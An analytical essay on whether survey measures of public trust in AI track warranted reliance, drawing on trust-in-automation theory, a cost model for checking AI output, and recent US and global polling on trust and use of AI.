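# Whether survey measures of trust in AI track warranted reliance

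## Trust, reliance and when reliance is warranted

Polls on trust in artificial intelligence (AI) ask people how far they trust AI systems or the information that comes from them. The answers matter mainly for what they suggest about behaviour, since safety and usefulness both depend on whether people act on AI output when they should and hold back otherwise. In the United States, trust does not seem to have risen with use. The polling centre AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of chatbots had nearly doubled in two years while the public stayed sceptical of AI, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found use rising and trust low. Some readers conclude that the public is too wary of a useful tool, others that users are rightly wary after seeing its mistakes. A Quinnipiac computer scientist, quoted in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more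 than ever while trusting it less*, called the combination a "contradiction". Whether rising use contradicts low trust depends on what trust is and how it relates to what people do.

### An attitude and a behaviour

Research on AI still uses a definition of trust written for earlier automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning they could lose something. People don't need to trust a source when they can see at a glance that its answer is right, and they have little reason to ask whether to trust it if they would lose nothing by a wrong answer.

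In the model that Lee and See take from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A nurse may believe that a dosage program is usually right, feel confident in it and intend to use its figure, but still work out the dose by hand because the program takes too long to open. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people act on their trust. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance".

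Stated trust is what people say about trusting AI in a poll or questionnaire. Reliance, which some studies call dependence or compliance, is the observable behaviour of acting on an AI system's output. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, point out that researchers have used "trust" for both. One team counted how often people followed a machine's prediction, another gave people a survey scale, and both reported their results as findings about trust. Confusing the two can lead researchers to wrongly infer from questionnaires alone that people will use a system, or from behaviour alone that they trust it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust.

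Reliance can be hard to identify even from behaviour. If a doctor settles on a diagnosis before the software offers the same one, her final answer does not show whether she relied on the software. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define a person's level of reliance only over cases where the person's own judgement differs from the system's advice.

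A system's trustworthiness is how well it does what people rely on it to do. Lee and See divide the information that trust can be based on into three kinds: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Someone who thinks a chatbot is accurate but doubts the motives of the company behind it might tell a pollster that she distrusts AI and still consult it every day, without contradicting herself.

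### How well trust fits a system

Lee and See give three tests of whether trust matches what a system can do. One is calibration, which is how closely a person's level of trust matches the system's capability. It is easiest to measure by comparing how accurate the person thinks the system is with how accurate it actually is. If a tool is 70% accurate, a user who thinks it is 90% accurate overtrusts it by 20 points, and one who thinks it is 50% accurate distrusts it by 20 points.

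Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose three tools are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a user estimates their accuracy at 75%, 78% and 80%. The user's average estimate is within one point of the tools' average accuracy. But the estimates span only 5 points while the actual accuracies span 35, so the user will rely too much on the worst tool and too little on the best.

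Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. With high functional specificity, a person trusts a system for the tasks it does well and doubts it on the rest. With high temporal specificity, trust falls when conditions turn bad and recovers afterwards. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Years of good service may well have justified the crew's general trust in such equipment, but that trust did not fall when the system malfunctioned. A poll question about "AI" in general measures trust with very low specificity, because respondents must give a single answer for every system, task and occasion.

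The finest level of analysis is the single output. Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones at this level, and a user can lack it even when perfectly calibrated. For example, a user may know that a tool errs one time in ten but not be able to tell which outputs are wrong.

When trust fits automation poorly, the result is misuse or disuse, terms Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make bad decisions. Lee and See give the example of an Airbus A320 crew who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. One route to misuse is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and so to share its errors. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when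 paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. For single outputs, the corresponding terms are over-reliance (accepting a wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting a correct one).

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who ignore how rarely the hazardous condition occurs. In a hypothetical system, a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 hours, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, the alarm will sound 99 times for real faults and 999 times falsely, so about one alarm in eleven is real. Operators who doubt each alarm have judged its reliability about right, but they may still be wrong to ignore it if a missed fault would do enough harm.

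### Warranted trust and warranted reliance

All of these tests compare trust with a system's capability, but they don't establish what caused the trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a program with a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a user who judges by the interface will often end up trusting a good model. That trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone made the model worse. A researcher could test for this by measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. The amount by which trust changes shows how far it was warranted. Distrust is likewise warranted if a real incapacity of the system causes it.

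A person can have the right level of trust in an AI system by luck. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), warranted trust is expected to be mostly appropriate, but appropriate trust need not be warranted. Trust that is right by luck does no harm until the system changes, which AI systems often do.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust always concerns a particular undertaking, which they call a contract. A user may trust a model to be accurate without trusting it to protect private data, so a claim about trust is incomplete unless it names the contract.

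Warranted reliance applies the idea of warranted trust to behavior rather than attitude. A person's reliance is warranted if it is justified by what they could know beforehand about the system's accuracy, the stakes and the effort of checking. In most experiments, appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which can be judged only once the outcome is known.

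The two standards can disagree about the same act. Suppose an insurance clerk judges claims correctly 80% of the time, has no way to check them further, and has a system that she knows is right 95% of the time. Over 100 claims, she can expect about 20 errors alone and about 5 if she follows the system. Because she can't tell which of the system's answers are wrong, she is warranted in following it on every claim, including the five it gets wrong. An experimenter would score her reliance on those five as over-reliance. If she rejected the system's advice on a whim and the advice happened to be wrong, the experimenter would score her as relying appropriately.

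Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) call the two standards "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded" reliance and argue for the second. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky result did not choose badly. They also argue that if two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail, it makes no sense to approve of following an AI's advice on one and condemn it on the other just because one borrower later defaulted.

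Judging by strategy raises the harder question of what information the person's expectation should rest on. The least demanding basis Fok and Weld consider is past performance, which supports only a blanket policy of always or never deferring. Features of the current case let a person defer selectively. For example, experienced photographers leave a camera on automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it errs. A person can also use the advice itself. If a system rarely gives false positives, a user can accept its positives and save scrutiny for its negatives. A blanket policy is less warranted the better a person could have done with the information available.

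The strategy standard requires an estimate of how the system and the person would each perform, and Fok and Weld concede that someone who estimates badly may follow the strategy faithfully and still do worse. Outcomes are easier to count, which helps explain why experiments use them. Guo and colleagues object that counting outcomes also treats all mistakes alike, although following the system is at most a small fault when its chance of being right was nearly the same as the person's own, and a large one when it was much lower. They would weigh reliance by what the person could expect to gain or lose from it.

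### When checking pays

The clerk could only accept or reject. Most users of AI have another option, which is to check, and the same weighing of gains and losses tells them when to do it. Let *p* be the system's accuracy, *L* the loss from acting on an error and *c* the cost of a check that catches every error. Accepting output unchecked costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so checking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

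Suppose an error costs $100 and a check costs $3. If a system is 95% accurate, the expected loss without checking is $5, so checking is worthwhile. At 98% accuracy, the expected loss falls to $2, which is less than the cost of the check. The two are equal at 97%. A person who stops checking as a system improves from 95% to 98% may therefore look complacent while acting sensibly.

When the system was 95% accurate and the person checked every output, no errors got through. Once it was 98% accurate and the person stopped checking, two errors got through in every hundred outputs. Anyone who counted only the wrong outputs the person accepted would conclude that over-reliance had risen, even though the total cost per case had fallen from 3 to 2.

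The threshold moves with the stakes and with the price and quality of the check:

| Loss from an error | Cost of a check | Errors the check catches | Accuracy above which checking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | all | 97% |
| 1,000 | 3 | all | 99.7% |
| 100 | 1 | all | 99% |
| 100 | 3 | half | 94% |

The same 98% accurate system can therefore warrant unchecked use for a dinner recipe but a check on every output for a drug dose. The last row may be the least intuitive. Checking is less useful when the checker misses more errors, so a person who knows she misses half of them has reason to stop checking at a lower system accuracy than a colleague who catches more.

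Recent work on AI in the workplace builds on the same trade-off. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), deeper checks cost more, and finding an error adds the cost of redoing the task, so checking is somewhat less attractive than the simple rule implies. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of checking may limit the use of AI in regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. Copying fields out of a document is slow but quick to verify, so a tool saves work even if someone reviews everything. When a task depends on judgement, a proper check can take nearly as much work as making the decision afresh, so the tool saves little.

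Under this rule, poor calibration does harm only when it puts the user's estimate of accuracy on the wrong side of the threshold for checking. If an error costs 100 and a check costs 3, checking is worthwhile when accuracy is below 97%. A user who thinks a 95% accurate system is only 80% accurate is off by 15 points but loses nothing by the mistake, because checking is the right choice at either figure. A user who thinks the same system is 98% accurate is off by only three points but stops checking, and loses 5 per case on average instead of 3.

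Checking only the cases where the system is more likely to be wrong can be better than checking everything or nothing. Suppose the 98% accurate system is right on 99.5% of routine cases, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and on 84.5% of unusual ones. Over 100 cases, checking everything costs 300 and checking nothing has an expected cost of 200. For a user who can recognise the unusual cases and checks only those, the expected cost is 75, made up of 30 for the checks and 45 for errors on routine cases. Jacovi and colleagues give an extreme example: users can justifiably trust a model on particular cases even if it is no better than a coin toss overall, provided they can tell which kinds of case it tends to get right.

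There are three views of how the public's answers to trust polls relate to warranted reliance. The first is that low stated trust means people use AI less than its accuracy warrants and miss out on the benefit. The second is that falling trust means people are learning where AI fails and adjusting their reliance to match. The third is that the polls measure something other than reliance, so neither low nor falling figures show whether people use AI well.

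## What trust polls ask and what they report

All three views rest on figures labelled "trust in AI", but pollsters get these figures by asking about quite different things. Some ask whether AI produces accurate information. Others ask about AI in general, the companies behind it, letting it make decisions, or the governments that might regulate it. A low figure on one of these questions is poor evidence of a low figure on another.

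### What pollsters ask people to trust

Questions about the accuracy of AI output come closest to measuring reliance, because people need some estimate of accuracy to decide whether to check it. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans "how much of the time" they think they can trust information generated by AI, and 21% answered most or almost all of the time. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked in November 2025 "how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 50% had some or a lot of trust. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll funded by the data organisation USAFacts, asked how confident people were that information from AI chatbots or search results is "reliable and factual", and 9% were extremely or very confident.

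Many sources of information get low trust ratings, not just AI. When AP-NORC asked about sources of information on the government, 7% of adults trusted chatbots a great deal or quite a bit, the lowest share for any source on the list. The figure was 11% for federal agencies, 12% for social media, 20% for national newspapers and 27% for public broadcasters, the highest. Someone who distrusts nearly every source will probably distrust chatbots too, however accurate they are.

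A few surveys, such as the international study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, ask how much people trust AI systems in general. More often, pollsters ask how people feel about AI or what effects they expect from it, which are not really questions about trust. In Quinnipiac's March poll, for example, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but a person could expect that because they think AI works well.

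Questions about companies vary just as much. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a survey by Bentley University and the pollster Gallup, reported by Semafor, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Those businesses include any bank or shop that uses AI, even if it develops none. The lowest figure is from the campaign group Demand Progress, whose *National AI Toplines* (2025) found that 12% of likely voters trusted the companies developing AI to "adequately prioritize safety". *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, measures "AI trust" by whether people trust AI brands "to do the right thing". Comparing these figures can't show whether trust has risen or fallen, because the respondents, the companies and what the companies are trusted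 to do all differ.

Pollsters sometimes ask whether people would let AI make decisions that affect them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% said they would refuse a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. Quinnipiac also asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. In that case, 81% wanted both AI and a human to read them, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. People who fully believed the tool was more accurate could still have chosen both, because a second reader is worth having if it catches some of the first one's errors and a missed tumour would do serious harm. A Quinnipiac computer scientist took the result as a sign of distrust, although 84% wanted AI involved.

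Polls also measure trust in the oversight of AI, which is distinct from trust in AI itself. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports how far people in 25 countries trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia are the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. In the United States, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. Respondents could give that answer because they distrust AI, the companies or the government, and the question doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

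### How the answer options change the figure

Even polls on the same object can give very different numbers. The 21%, 50% and 9% above all describe Americans' trust in AI information, measured within about nine months. Much of the difference comes from which answers the pollster counts as trust. NORC's 50% combines the 45% who had "some" trust with the 5% who had "a lot". Adding the "somewhat confident" group to AP-NORC's 9% also gives 50%, and adding the "only some of the time" group to Quinnipiac's 21% gives 70%. Advocates on either side could therefore find a figure that suits them in a good poll.

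The wording of the middle options also matters, because "some trust" sounds mildly favourable while "only some of the time" sounds like a warning. Quinnipiac's version asks for something like a frequency, which a researcher could in principle compare with how often AI is right. But "most of the time" covers everything from 51% to perhaps 95%.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), an article on the statistics site Our World in Data, compares five surveys of general opinion of AI to see whether the way a question is asked changes the result. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people take it and fewer report a positive view. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer and 9% chose the positive one. All five surveys still found more negative than positive views.

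Other polls show the same pattern, with some complications. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) and YouGov (2026) ask about effects on society.

| Poll | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
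|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% equally concerned and excited |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 40% | 16% | 31% equally positive and negative |
| YouGov, March 2026 | 47% | 16% | 27% equally positive and negative |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 52% | 14% | 13% not much difference |
| NORC, November 2025 | 54% | 37% | 9% no difference |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 55% | 34% | None offered |

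The first three polls offer an answer for people who see both good and bad in AI. In Quinnipiac's, they must pick a side or decline to answer, and about a third of the sample picks the positive side. Far fewer people choose "no difference" than "equally positive and negative", since hardly anyone who sees large effects in both directions would call that no difference. AP-NORC's positive share is probably also low because the poll told people they could say they were unsure, and 21% did. It also asked about the next ten years, while NORC had asked about the next twenty. The clearest example of a popular middle option is in Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, where a majority of Americans called AI's impact on society mixed, 35% called it negative and 10% called it positive.

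Polls reliably find that American opinion of AI leans negative. The size of the lean depends heavily on the form of the question, so a drop from 34% positive in one poll to 9% in another would not be evidence that opinion had changed.

### Which series rise and which fall

Finding a trend requires following one question in one poll over time. Quinnipiac has asked at least twice how often people think they can trust information from AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that 22% answered most or almost all of the time in April 2025, and 21% in March 2026. The share answering "hardly ever" rose from 24% to 27%. The March poll surveyed 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier poll had a similar margin, chance could plausibly explain any change smaller than about 5 points, including both of these. The Decoder reported in its headline that Americans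 were trusting AI less, but correctly described trust as flat in the article itself.

Trust in AI rose in AP-NORC's polls between 2024 and 2026. The share of adults who were not very or not at all confident that information from AI was reliable and factual fell from 64% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in the summer of 2026. AP-NORC surveyed 1,036 adults from 29 July to 10 August for the 2026 poll, which had a margin of error of 4.1 points, so the 15-point drop is well beyond chance. Most of the shift was only to "somewhat confident", which rose from 30% to 41%. The share with little or no trust in chatbots for information about the government also fell, from 81% to 71%, as did the share who thought chatbot results were rarely or never based on facts, from 51% to 41%.

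Both series can be right. AP-NORC compares 2024 with 2026, while Quinnipiac starts in 2025, so trust could have risen in the first year and then levelled off. Or people may have moved from strong to mild doubt, which AP-NORC's scale would show and Quinnipiac's might not, since both kinds of doubter could answer "only some of the time".

Opinion of AI's effects has worsened. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. For education, the share rose from 54% to 64%. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, the figure for daily life was 53%, little changed since March. The Bentley-Gallup survey asks a similar question, and the share answering that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026. Gallup (2026) describes this as a cooling, most marked among young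 adults, after two years of improving attitudes.

Part of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm than good seems to come from people who previously had no opinion. The share expecting more good than harm fell by 4 points, while the share without an opinion fell by 7. The pattern is clearer in the question about whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. The share saying they do not rose from 37% to 47%, the share saying they do stayed at 5%, and fewer people felt they knew too little to judge. The polls can't show which individuals changed their answers, but these figures suggest undecided people becoming critical more than supporters losing faith.

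In Pew's longer series, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in the survey of 22–28 June 2026. Concern has grown over time, as Pew's title states, but nearly all of the growth came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| What the poll measured | Earlier | Latest | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
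| Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University) | 22%, April 2025 | 21%, March 2026 | Trust flat |
| At least somewhat confident that AI information is reliable (AP-NORC) | 35%, summer 2024 | 50%, summer 2026 | Trust up |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44%, April 2025 | 53%, September 2026 | Opinion worse |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup, in Semafor) | 31%, 2025 | Nearly 40%, 2026 | Opinion worse |
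| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 52%, 2023 | 52%, June 2026 | Opinion flat |

Neither of the repeated questions about the accuracy of AI information shows trust falling, so any explanation of why Americans are losing trust in what AI tells them first needs evidence that they are. American opinion also should not be taken to represent the world's. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, while trust varies widely.

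Meanwhile, AI use has risen in every American series. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 24% of Americans used AI tools "often" in 2026, up from 17% the previous autumn. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%.

### How a trend can be false

A change in wording is the most obvious danger. AP-NORC's confidence series appears to begin in October 2023, when 61% lacked confidence. But the question then named "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Bing Chat" and left out search results, so the rise from 61% to 64% in 2024 may reflect only the new wording. Another item has a larger problem, because both the source and the election changed. In 2024, 7% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in "an AI chatbot" to provide accurate information about the outcome of the presidential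 election. In 2026, 15% had that much trust in "AI-powered search results" on the outcome of the midterms.

AP-NORC's news release gives those same two percentages as a rise in the use of AI-powered search results, from 7% to 15%. In the poll's full results, the only question about AI search with those figures is the one about trust, so the release seems to have presented a trust figure as a use figure. The release's other figure for use, a rise in daily chatbot use from 6% to 11%, comes from a question about how people get information about the government, so it leaves out people who use a chatbot daily only for other purposes, such as work or cooking. NORC had already asked a broader question about personal use in November 2025, and 21% said they used AI daily.

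Quinnipiac's figure for people who never use AI, which fell from 33% to 27%, also needs careful reading. Interviewers read out a list of activities and asked which ones people had used AI for. "Never" wasn't on the list, so people had to volunteer it. The 2026 list dropped writing emails and having conversations, and added medical advice, personal advice, companionship and writing in general. More people remember using AI when the list is longer or better, which could account for some of the fall. The share who gave no answer also fell, from 11% to 4%.

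A poll question can keep the same wording while people's experience of what it describes changes. AP-NORC asked about AI "search results" in both 2024 and 2026, but far more people had probably seen them by the second poll. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Some of the rise in confidence may come from people now thinking of a familiar search page instead of an unfamiliar chatbot.

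How pollsters reach people also affects their answers. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly selected landlines and mobile phones. NORC uses AmeriSpeak, a panel it recruits by random sampling, and 1,017 of the 1,036 people in AP-NORC's 2026 poll answered online. Demand Progress used web panels and questioned only likely voters. People may give more moderate answers to a live interviewer than they would online, and a panel of online volunteers is likely to contain too many AI users. These errors mostly cancel out of a trend if the pollster keeps the same method throughout, but not if someone combines two pollsters' figures into one trend line.

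Pollsters also weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Quinnipiac University (2026) lists party identification and 2024 presidential vote among the weights for its June 2026 poll, along with region, gender, age, education and race. Adding a weight such as party identification between two waves can change a result only if the groups answer differently. In the March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. If new weights moved 5 points of the sample from Democrats to Republicans, the share of very concerned adults would fall by about 1 point. Trust in AI information would hardly change, because 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans trusted it most or almost all of the time. A change in party weights is therefore unlikely to have distorted the flat trust series.

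Changes in who uses AI are harder to account for. NORC measured trust only in November 2025, but it measured use three times that year. The share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April to 38% in November. In November, 80% of daily users, 73% of weekly users and 56% of occasional users had some or a lot of trust in AI information, compared with 20% of people who never used AI. If each group had the same level of trust in April, 67% of users and 43% of all adults would have trusted AI information that month.

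If 13% of adults then started using AI and no one changed their mind, trust among all adults would stay at 43%, but trust among users would drop to 57%, because the new users trust AI less than existing users do. A survey of users alone would show a fall of 10 points. In practice the fall would be smaller, since people who take up AI probably trust it more than those who continue to avoid it. Yearly surveys of a single occupation, such as Stack Overflow's survey of software developers, have a similar problem if the mix of respondents changes.

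Polls of all adults can show the opposite. If the new users came to trust AI as much as established users do, trust among adults would rise from 43% to 49% without any established user becoming more trusting. This may explain some of the rise in AP-NORC's series. A pollster could check by questioning the same people again after a year, or by reporting trust separately for new users, established users and people who still don't use AI.

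## The view that low trust means AI is used too little

On the first view, low trust matters because it keeps people from using AI that would help them. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), a think-tank paper, warns that low trust "can lead to significant opportunity cost" by slowing the spread of systems that work well. It compares AI to genetically modified crops, which could help relieve food shortages but remain a small market in many countries because of public hostility. If the comparison holds, a trust poll is an early warning, because a government can ask people about a system before launching it but can count those who stay away only afterwards.

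### Who makes the argument

The Tony Blair Institute wants the British government to adopt AI faster. In its survey of 3,727 UK adults, 38% named lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using it, more than named any other barrier. Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, is also concerned because he thinks Britain has little chance of matching the United States and China in developing AI, so its best hope is to lead in using it (Computing, *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*). Margetts and Mökander (2025), in *New report calls for decisive government action*, add that a lack of trust would leave disadvantaged groups behind. Their article appeared on the Oxford Internet Institute's site, but it isn't independent support, since Helen Margetts contributed to the think tank's paper.

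People who work with governments make a similar case. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) calls public perceptions "a critical factor" in whether government AI is legitimate and effective. Kathy Peach, a director at the innovation charity Nesta, says in Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) that the UK's adoption plan is "bound to fail" without public support. To build trust, she recommends public consultations like those her team runs on AI tools. In one, on Magic Notes, a tool for social workers, 74% of participants thought after discussion that the benefits outweighed the risks.

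The best-known academic advocate of this view is Nicole Gillespie, who holds a chair in trust at Melbourne Business School. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* quotes her as calling public trust "central to sustained acceptance and adoption". The consulting firm KPMG helps to fund her research, though her team says it works independently. KPMG's global head of AI, David Rowlands, says in the same release that "AI's potential can only be fully realised if people trust the systems". He also mentions the firm's "Trusted AI" work for clients, so KPMG earns money from work on the problem he describes. SAS, which also has a commercial interest because it sells AI software, warns in *Global study finds many government organizations overrelying on unproven AI* that some organisations underuse reliable AI because they distrust it, while others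 rely too much on AI that nobody has properly tested.

Most people who hold this view would gain if AI were used more, or if more organisations paid for help with trust. That doesn't make them wrong, because avoiding AI can waste time. Suppose a report takes 30 minutes to write by hand, while an AI draft takes 10 minutes to produce and check. If the draft is unusable, the person then writes the report by hand. When 80% of drafts are usable, the average report takes 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 minutes. When only half are usable, it takes 25 minutes, which is still faster than writing every report by hand. Someone who refuses the tool because it is often wrong may therefore be right about its accuracy and still lose time.

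### From trust to intention to use

The theory behind the argument is the technology acceptance model, which researchers first built for earlier information technology. In the basic model, people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use, and those who intend to use it generally do. Later versions add trust to the model, with a chain from belief to behaviour much like the one Lee and See describe. The beliefs that matter most are that the system can do the job and will operate with integrity.

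Studies of AI support the middle of this chain. In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, Choung, David and Ross (2022) report two studies in which people who trusted AI more had a stronger intention to use it. They separated trust in how well AI functions from the kind of trust people place in other people. Both predicted intention, but trust in functioning had the larger total effect.

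*The Role of Trust and Attitudes in the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 40 studies with 36,403 participants. The path from perceived usefulness to trust had a coefficient of 0.75. The path from trust to intention had a coefficient of 0.43, so a person one standard deviation higher in trust would be 0.43 standard deviations higher in intention, with the model's other variables held constant. Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.32, the effect of perceived usefulness on intention through trust.

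In Choung and colleagues' model, trust makes AI seem more useful, while in Samaniego Cho and colleagues' model, usefulness makes people trust it. Correlations alone can fit either order, but the order matters for policy. If usefulness comes first, a government that wants more people to use AI should make it more useful, and a campaign to raise trust might achieve little.

The strongest link between trust and intention comes from medicine. Kleine (2024), in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, combined 18 samples totaling 3,871 health care practitioners and medical students. After correction for measurement error, trust had a correlation of 0.73 with intention to use the systems, higher than any other predictor, including the belief that the system would improve one's work (0.66). Some of this correlation may come from asking nearly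 the same question twice. One item used to measure trust reads "I believe AI could provide completely accurate diagnosis assistant service", and anyone who agrees with that will probably also say they intend to use it.

However, only three of the 18 samples, with 478 people in total, measured actual use rather than intention. In those three, the corrected correlation between intention and use was 0.85, but Kleine warns that practitioners may say they intend to use a system and then hesitate when it arrives. Even if this correlation and the 0.73 between trust and intention are both right, and trust affects use only through intention, the correlation between trust and use would be 0.73 × 0.85, or about 0.62. Trust would then account for about 38% of the variation in use.

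Use of AI can also be unwarranted. The acceptance model predicts whether a doctor will adopt a system, but it doesn't distinguish good systems from bad ones. Kleine therefore advises hospitals to prevent staff from mistaking poor systems for good ones. Acceptance research addresses only whether distrust reduces use. To show that people use AI too little, one would also have to show that the extra use would do more good than harm.

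### The Melbourne and KPMG study

The largest survey that advocates cite is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, who responded online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each person read about one kind of AI, chosen at random from four: generative AI, AI that informs doctors' decisions, AI that informs hiring and promotion, and AI in general. They then answered seven questions about their willingness to trust it, including their willingness to rely on its output and to share personal information with it. This willingness is closer to an intention than to the attitude that Lee and See call trust, but it is still self-reported.

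Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The University of Melbourne's release says that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI", which is true only if those who were neither are counted as unwilling. Each country's sample was about the same size, so Estonia counts about as much as India towards the 46%, which is therefore not quite a world figure. Willingness was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones, and ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria.

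More people believed that AI systems produce accurate and helpful output (65%) than believed that they are safe, secure and ethical (52%). In the study's statistical model, confidence in the laws and institutions around AI was the best predictor of trust, well ahead of the benefits people expected from AI.

Gillespie and colleagues could compare the results for 17 of the countries with a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw it as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. They questioned different people each time, so they can't say which individuals changed their minds. The comparison covers AI in general and AI in health care and hiring. It leaves out respondents who answered about generative AI, because the 2022 survey didn't ask about it, although in 2024 many people asked about "AI" probably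 thought of chatbots.

Over the same two years, the share of employees in those countries who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. In Brazil, trust in AI at work fell from 77% to 56% while use rose from 77% to 85%. A defender of the trust-deficit argument can reply that use would have risen even more if trust had not fallen. Two surveys can't rule that out, but they show that falling trust is a poor predictor of falling use.

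### Low trust and careless use together

The study's most quoted figure on behaviour is that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating it. This counts anyone who has ever done so at work, with 24 points from people who said they did it "rarely" and 42 points from people who did it at least sometimes. The figure describes a different group of people from the 46% who are willing to trust AI. It is also easy to confuse with another 66% in the study, the share of all respondents who use AI at least every few months.

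| Figure | What it measures | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | Willing to trust AI | All respondents, each asked about one of four kinds of AI |
| 52%, then 43% | Willing to rely on AI | Adults in 17 countries in 2022 and 2024, generative AI excluded |
| 53% | Willing to trust AI at work | All employees |
| 66% | Have relied on AI output at work without evaluating it | Employees, apparently only those who use AI at work |
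| 12% | Distrust is a reason for not using AI | Employees who never use AI at work |

Some unchecked reliance is sensible, since checking isn't always worth the effort, and the question didn't cover what was at stake. But 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and only about half said they regularly examined its output critically. Many people evidently use AI with too little care, even though fewer than half of the public say they are willing to trust it. This suggests that low trust doesn't reliably produce caution.

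Gillespie and colleagues attribute the high use to the gap between people's trust in AI's ability and their trust in its integrity. People use AI because they expect it to help with their tasks, even though they worry about its safety and its effects on society. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the carelessness comes from poor training, weak workplace rules and pressure to keep up. About half of employees feared being left behind if they didn't use AI, and employees under more strain reported more careless use.

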